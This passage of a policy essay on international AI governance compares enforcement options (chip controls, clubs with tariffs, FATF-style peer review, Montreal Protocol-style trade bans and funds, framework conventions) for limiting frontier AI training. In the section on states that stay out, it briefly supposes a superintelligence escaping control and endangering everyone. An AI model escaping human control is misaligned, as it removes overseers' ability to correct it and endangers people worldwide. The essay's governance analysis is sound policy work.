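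Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. Models have improved greatly since then. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist, and the US administration's hostility to international control suggests that this hasn't changed.

### States that stay out

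Members could not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to outsiders unless the coalition approved and tracked the sales. Most countries can't make advanced chips, so this rule would prevent many of them from building large new data centres. It would do little about a country that already had a few thousand chips.

If credible evidence showed that any state was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or take the matter to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by force. These measures would apply even to states that had never joined because, Scher and colleagues argue, a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, whether or not the state that built it had signed.

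The argument for using force to stop a secret training run is consistent if the danger is as great as its proponents believe. Governments that are less certain will weigh that danger against the risk of war, especially with a country that has nuclear weapons. The evidence would often be ambiguous, since a secret training run can resemble ordinary computing. International law generally allows force only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's approval. The United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions, so it could approve action against smaller states but never against either of them. Other countries might reasonably see this as two powers keeping the right to police everyone else.

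### Enforcement inside China and the United States

Each government would have to enforce the rules on its own companies. China already requires developers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. But its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that is not offered to the public, and a training limit would have to cover that research. China would need a new rule and an agency to enforce it. The ministries that oversee industry, energy planning and state security would probably also be involved.

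China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a useful test because mining, like frontier AI, uses many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to almost nothing that summer but was back to about 21% by January 2022. These figures relied on miners' internet addresses, which can mislead. Still, they suggest that Beijing can shut down large sites quickly but struggles to stop smaller ones from reopening in secret. Frontier developers are easier to watch than miners because there are fewer of them, though a thousand hidden chips would break the proposed limit.

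Local officials may also protect companies that bring in investment. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China made a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer. Scientists traced the emissions using air samples from South Korea and Japan, and the emissions fell sharply after Chinese authorities acted. Outside detection helped the central government enforce its own promise. The same method would not work for AI training runs, which release no gas that a neighbouring country can measure.

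Military computing would be the hardest to inspect. A civilian regulator is unlikely to have authority over the People's Liberation Army, and employees who reported a secret project to foreigners could be charged with spying. The United States has a similar problem with classified data centres. It would also need Congress to pass a law limiting training, and courts might strike down a ban on publishing research as a violation of free speech. Neither government's laws would be enough to reassure the other, so both would have to let inspectors into sites that they now keep secret even from most of their own officials.

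## How a partial arrangement becomes a wider one

A partial arrangement grows when outsiders conclude that they would do better inside it. A government should join if

*B* + *P* > *C* + *A*

*B* is the benefit that only members receive, and *P* is the penalty that outsiders suffer. *C* is the cost of complying, and *A* is any advantage over rivals that the government would give up.

Benefits that outsiders get without joining do not count towards *B*. If ten countries make their AI models less likely to attack foreign computers, an eleventh becomes safer too. It can free-ride, which means benefiting from the others' work without contributing.

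For the United States and China, *A* may be the largest term. A government that believes it is ahead would lose part of its lead if it accepted a delay alone, but might lose very little if its main rival accepted the same delay at the same time. Each government's decision therefore depends on the other's, and a group that includes neither has little influence over *A*.

### Making it expensive to stay out

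*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) uses a model of 15 regions to study when governments would join an agreement to cut carbon emissions. Members of the club adopt a minimum carbon price. To make staying out expensive, they also charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into each product.

In one example, the other high-income countries have already joined, the carbon price is $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join too. The table, rearranged from Nordhaus's figures, shows what would change if it did.

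| Effect of joining on the United States, per year | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Less climate damage | +$3.4 billion | +$3.4 billion |
| Gains from charging outsiders the tariff | 0 | +$36.7 billion |
| Losses avoided by not paying it | 0 | +$15.6 billion |
| Extra cost of cutting emissions | −$11.6 billion | −$11.6 billion |
| Net effect | −$8.2 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, the United States would pay $11.6 billion for $3.4 billion of benefit, because its emissions cuts mostly benefit other countries. With a 4% tariff, joining is clearly better. However, the largest gain comes from taxing outsiders, and it disappears once everyone has joined. The threat of the tariff then has to keep members from leaving. Nordhaus estimates that a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside, slightly more than the $8.2 billion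 it would save by leaving.

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in nearly every region, while a price of $50 required about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the cost of the tariff stays the same, so at a high enough price governments prefer to pay the tariff.

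An AI club would face the same limit. To avoid a modest penalty, a government might share test results and incident reports, but it would not accept a long delay in training.

Nordhaus's figures do not apply to AI, and some of his assumptions fit it badly. In his model, members gain from taxing outsiders, whereas a country that bans a leading American AI model deprives its own companies of it. He assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but President Trump has already threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. His model also has no equivalent of *A*, because a country does not gain a lasting lead over its rivals by emitting more carbon.

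How much a partial club achieves also depends on the kind of harm. In Nordhaus's model, damage rises steadily with emissions, so a club that covers 90% of them achieves most of what a complete one would. He did not model a catastrophic threshold, and says a threshold would raise different problems. Some AI risks may be closer to that case, since one developer outside the club could cause a disaster however careful the members were.

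### Starting with the most committed

The club's founders also have to decide whom to invite first. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argued for starting with the states most committed to cooperation and admitting others as they become willing to accept the same standard.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) explains the reasoning with an example of 11 states that pollute the same body of water and disagree about how strict a limit to set. If all 11 vote on a common limit by simple majority, the sixth-strictest preference wins. If the five states that want the strictest limits start alone, the third-strictest preference wins, so the limit is stricter. The five can then keep that limit and wait for the others.

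Gilligan objects that starting small helps only if every member must accept the same limit. If members can accept different limits, a reluctant state can promise a little without weakening anyone else's promise, so leaving it out achieves nothing. He also points out that some successful bodies began large. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies.

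Each argument applies to a different part of AI oversight. Countries can have different duties to report incidents or inspect data centres, so there is little reason to exclude Kenya for being unable to do everything Britain can. But if members share a test for entering their markets and one reluctant member insists on an easier one, developers face an easier test in every member's market. Founders could therefore open incident reporting to every country while leaving decisions about the test to a smaller group.

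Admission is also less orderly in practice than in the theory. In Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, Christina Davis argues that a country's alignment with powerful members predicts its admission better than its policies do. Rivals face more conditions and longer delays. A club of American allies might therefore keep China waiting even if China met its standards, although China's membership would reduce *A* for the United States more than any other country's would.

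### Several bodies instead of one

A wider arrangement can consist of several organisations. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works this way, through UN treaties, a scientific panel, development funds, and coalitions of cities and companies.

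Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because separate bodies can make progress on several problems at once, and each can choose the members it needs. Governments can also begin with non-binding agreements where a treaty would take too long. But nobody is responsible for filling the gaps between bodies, and a government dissatisfied with one can turn to another or create its own. The second problem has already appeared in AI, with China founding a 29-country organisation in Shanghai and the United States gathering its own partners.

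Overlapping bodies may be enough for science, testing and incident reports. If two institutes test the same model, they waste some money but may catch each other's mistakes. Overlapping bodies are less suitable for enforcing a limit on training, because a developer can avoid the limit by training in just one country that none of them covers.

### Three attempts to grow

Governments have tried to widen small agreements in other fields, with very different results.

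| | Financial Action Task Force | Montreal Protocol | Multilateral Agreement on Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop money laundering and terrorist financing | Protect the ozone layer | Protect foreign investors |
| Start | July 1989 | Signed in September 1987, in force from January 1989 | Talks began in 1995 |
| Early members | 16 | 29 states and the European Community | 29 countries and the European Community took part in the talks |
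| Later reach | 40 members; more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards | 198 parties | None; talks ended in December 1998 |
| Pressure on outsiders | Public lists that banks act on | Trade bans, and money for poorer members | Almost none |

### Lists that banks read

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set common standards against money laundering. Officials and experts from other countries examine each member's laws and how well it enforces them. According to Japan's Ministry of Finance, they grade 40 technical items on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Nine regional bodies carry out similar reviews of countries that are not FATF members, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains.

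A country with serious gaps agrees to an action plan and goes on the grey list. In June 2026, FATF (2026) removed Algeria and Namibia after visits confirmed that they had completed their plans. FATF asks governments to apply extra checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to the worst cases, which are on its black list, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta.

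Banks and investors often treat FATF's grey list as a warning, even though FATF does not ask for extra checks on the listed countries. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Members therefore impose a large penalty at little cost to themselves, without each passing a tariff.

FATF also reviews the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Both were due to receive assessors in 2026, according to FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026). Both countries let outsiders examine how they supervise their banks. A review of how they supervise their AI developers would be more sensitive, but much less sensitive than giving a rival access to the developers' computers.

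However, FATF applies its pressure unevenly. Its members decide by consensus which countries to list, so a powerful country can keep itself off the list. In 2016 the United States received the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, yet FATF did not put it on the grey list. Countries can also pass the right laws without stopping much crime. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. An AI body could have the same problem if countries adopted the recommended laws but their regulators had nobody able to test an AI model.

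*Financial Action Task Force blacklist* records the criticism that some countries on FATF's early "non-cooperative" lists lacked the staff or money to comply. A penalty does little good when a government cannot do what FATF's members want.

### Trade bans and a fund

The Montreal Protocol combined penalties with help. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer and were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its first members were few, but they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan.

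Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. A country that stayed outside would gradually lose its suppliers and foreign customers, and these losses grew as more countries joined.

Poorer countries still had little reason to pay to fix a problem that richer ones had mostly caused. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to cover the additional cost of complying. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

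Nordhaus left such payments out of his model because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three countries agree to split a gain of 300 equally, taking 100 each. Two can then propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The Montreal fund reduced this danger by paying for specific costs, such as converting a factory, instead of dividing a general surplus. An AI fund could similarly pay for testing staff or secure computers in countries that lack them.

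The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, so a country could stop using them and still have refrigeration. A developer that gives up a more capable model has no harmless substitute that does the same work. CFCs were also physical goods that customs officers could stop at a border, though some smuggling continued, whereas a company can sell access to a model over the internet.

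### The investment agreement that nobody joined

The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, started negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1995. They planned to agree among themselves on strong protection for foreign investors, then invite developing countries to join. The agreement would have let investors sue governments directly before international arbitrators.

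Activists published a leaked draft in 1997, and hundreds of campaign groups objected that companies could use it to challenge environmental and labour laws. The negotiating governments also disagreed with one another. France and Canada wanted to exempt culture, and Europeans objected to American sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba. France withdrew in October 1998, and the talks ended two months later.

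The joining condition helps explain the failure. OECD countries were already fairly open to one another's investors, so *B* was small. Outsiders faced almost no penalty, and *C* grew as voters learned what their governments might have to give up. Developing countries had even less reason to join, because none had a vote on the text, though a few had observed the talks.

Investment protection spread anyway, through treaties between pairs of countries. The UN Conference on Trade and Development counted 385 such treaties at the end of 1989 and 1,857 ten years later. This supports Klein and Patrick's view that many small agreements can achieve some of what a large one would. The drawback was that companies and governments then had to deal with nearly two thousand different texts.

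### Certifying countries

One proposal for widening AI oversight, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), is to create an International AI Organization. It would certify countries whose laws and regulators met an international standard, leaving each country to supervise its own developers. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The proposal leaves out military AI.

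The organisation would resemble FATF more than a testing laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and American regulators would continue their present work, and the new body would examine how well they did it. It could adopt the testing network's guidance as part of its standard and use FATF's peer-review method. No foreign inspector would need a developer's model weights, which would remove one of the main objections to a treaty.

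Certification would be hard to apply to the United States. A standard that required countries to make testing mandatory would probably exclude it, because its developers can still decline federal tests. Members would then have to lower the standard or act against the country that supplies many of their AI services.

The import ban also looks too broad. A car may contain software written with the help of an American model, and the carmaker may not know which model. Members could enforce a ban on direct access to uncertified models more easily than a ban on every product made using those models.

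### Four institutions, one after another

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a longer sequence, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

1. Governments regulate large training runs at home, with risk assessments beforehand, security requirements, audits of data centres, and tests before release.
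2. An International AI Agency brings these rules into line with one another. It later monitors compliance and tries out inspections, and it also helps members benefit from AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that comply with the agency's rules can import the most advanced AI chips.
4. The United States and its allies train frontier models together in a partnership with companies. It starts with a pilot, gradually absorbs other projects, and finally seeks agreements with adversaries.

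Belfield's agency would grow out of the network of testing institutes and the AI summits, and the chip agreement would build on existing American, Japanese and Dutch export controls. The partnership would take over much more, because private developers would eventually stop training frontier models on their own. Belfield's agency might inspect companies and data centres directly, whereas the one proposed by Trager and colleagues would examine governments. Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

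Access to advanced chips is the main reason for countries to join at every stage. Belfield notes that each nuclear-related item under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Most countries have no other source of advanced chips, so losing access would be a severe penalty. But this threat has little effect on the United States, which controls much of the supply, and it is becoming less effective against China as Chinese developers switch to domestic chips.

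The first stage has also proved easier to reverse than Belfield expected. He counted President Biden's executive order on AI among the foundations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American state laws have since replaced some of it. Belfield acknowledges that his plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power, and that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for it.

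The nuclear precedent Belfield cites supports starting with limited powers. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its inspections are now much more intrusive, and by Belfield's count it has 178 member states, but this expansion took decades.

### A framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and arranges regular meetings, leaving detailed duties to later protocols that members can join separately. In 2026 Singapore's foreign minister and a group of 58 legislators called for one on AI. The main attraction is that a government can join the discussion before accepting inspections or limits.

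A framework convention can give governments a place to negotiate a protocol, but they also need a reason to join it. The Vienna Convention of March 1985, on protecting the ozone layer, required little beyond research and cooperation, but it led to the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol. In Nordhaus's simulations with no penalties for leaving, a coalition that started with the countries bound by Kyoto targets collapsed every time.

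The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that month. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not require governments to test frontier models. A new convention could concentrate on the risks it leaves out.

The UN's scientific panel on AI could provide evidence for the new convention, and the testing network could supply methods for a protocol on evaluation. A sensible first protocol would give every member the kind of incident warning that the United States and China have agreed to exchange. Members could share some warnings only with one another to give other countries a reason to join, but they would hesitate to withhold an urgent one, since an attack on a non-member's computers might spread to their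 own.

Limits on training would need a later protocol and much stronger verification. The United States is unlikely to join early because its government rejects global control. Other countries could adopt the convention without it, but a protocol that slows development probably would not work until the main developers' home countries join.

### Could starting small make things worse?

Early members may write rules that later ones refuse to accept. This happened with the investment agreement, and China could likewise reject an AI standard written by American companies and their allies. The EU may be tempted to write the rules alone, because companies that want European customers already have to follow its law.

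Founders can reduce the problem by giving newcomers a real vote. Since 1990, a vote to tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits has required majorities of both its developing and its developed members. An AI agreement could reopen its testing rules whenever a country with frontier developers joined, so that newcomers would not have to accept the original text unchanged. Founders would still have some advantage, since their companies would already have adapted.

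Voluntary bodies can also become an excuse for not passing laws. Companies may point to an industry authority or a signed pledge as evidence that legislation is unnecessary. Nuclear self-regulation probably worked better than the chemical industry's partly because a federal regulator backed it.

Voluntary measures can also lead to law. Developers had published safety frameworks for two years before California required them, which gave legislators something definite to write into the statute. Voluntary schemes are most dangerous when they replace a legal duty, so governments should keep existing laws, such as US state laws, until a binding replacement is working.

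A more serious danger is that a partial arrangement could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. If careful members slow down while everyone else races, the companies that take the least care could end up with the most advanced systems.

This objection is strong against unilateral pauses but much weaker against duties that take little time. A developer can report incidents, protect its model weights and admit evaluators without giving up much of its lead. For duties that would slow developers more, governments can commit on the condition that enough other countries join. The Montreal Protocol came into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption. An AI protocol could require reporting immediately but impose delays only once it covered countries with, for example, 90% of the computing power used for frontier training. No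 member would then have to slow down while a large competitor remained outside, though a single leading power could prevent the delays from starting by refusing to join. Governments would also need a reliable count of that computing power, and no such count exists yet.

The last objection is that AI may advance faster than institutions can grow. The Montreal Protocol took 22 years after its signing to reach every UN member, and FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries 11 years after it was founded. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of persuading states to take part as main problems for an international standards body. It cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a computing threshold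 set at the start of a ten-year negotiation would be 100,000 times too high by the end.

Governments can write a treaty that lets them update such numbers later. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratifications. They agreed in 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs, in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 to end it by 1996 in developed countries. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical committee revise thresholds and tests every few months.

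Even this would be slow compared with AI development, since the Protocol's members took three years to agree on their first major revision. A new comprehensive treaty would probably take longer still, so the speed of AI is a poor reason to wait for one. A dangerous model may appear long before the other countries have joined, which is a good reason to give the first members emergency powers over their own developers.
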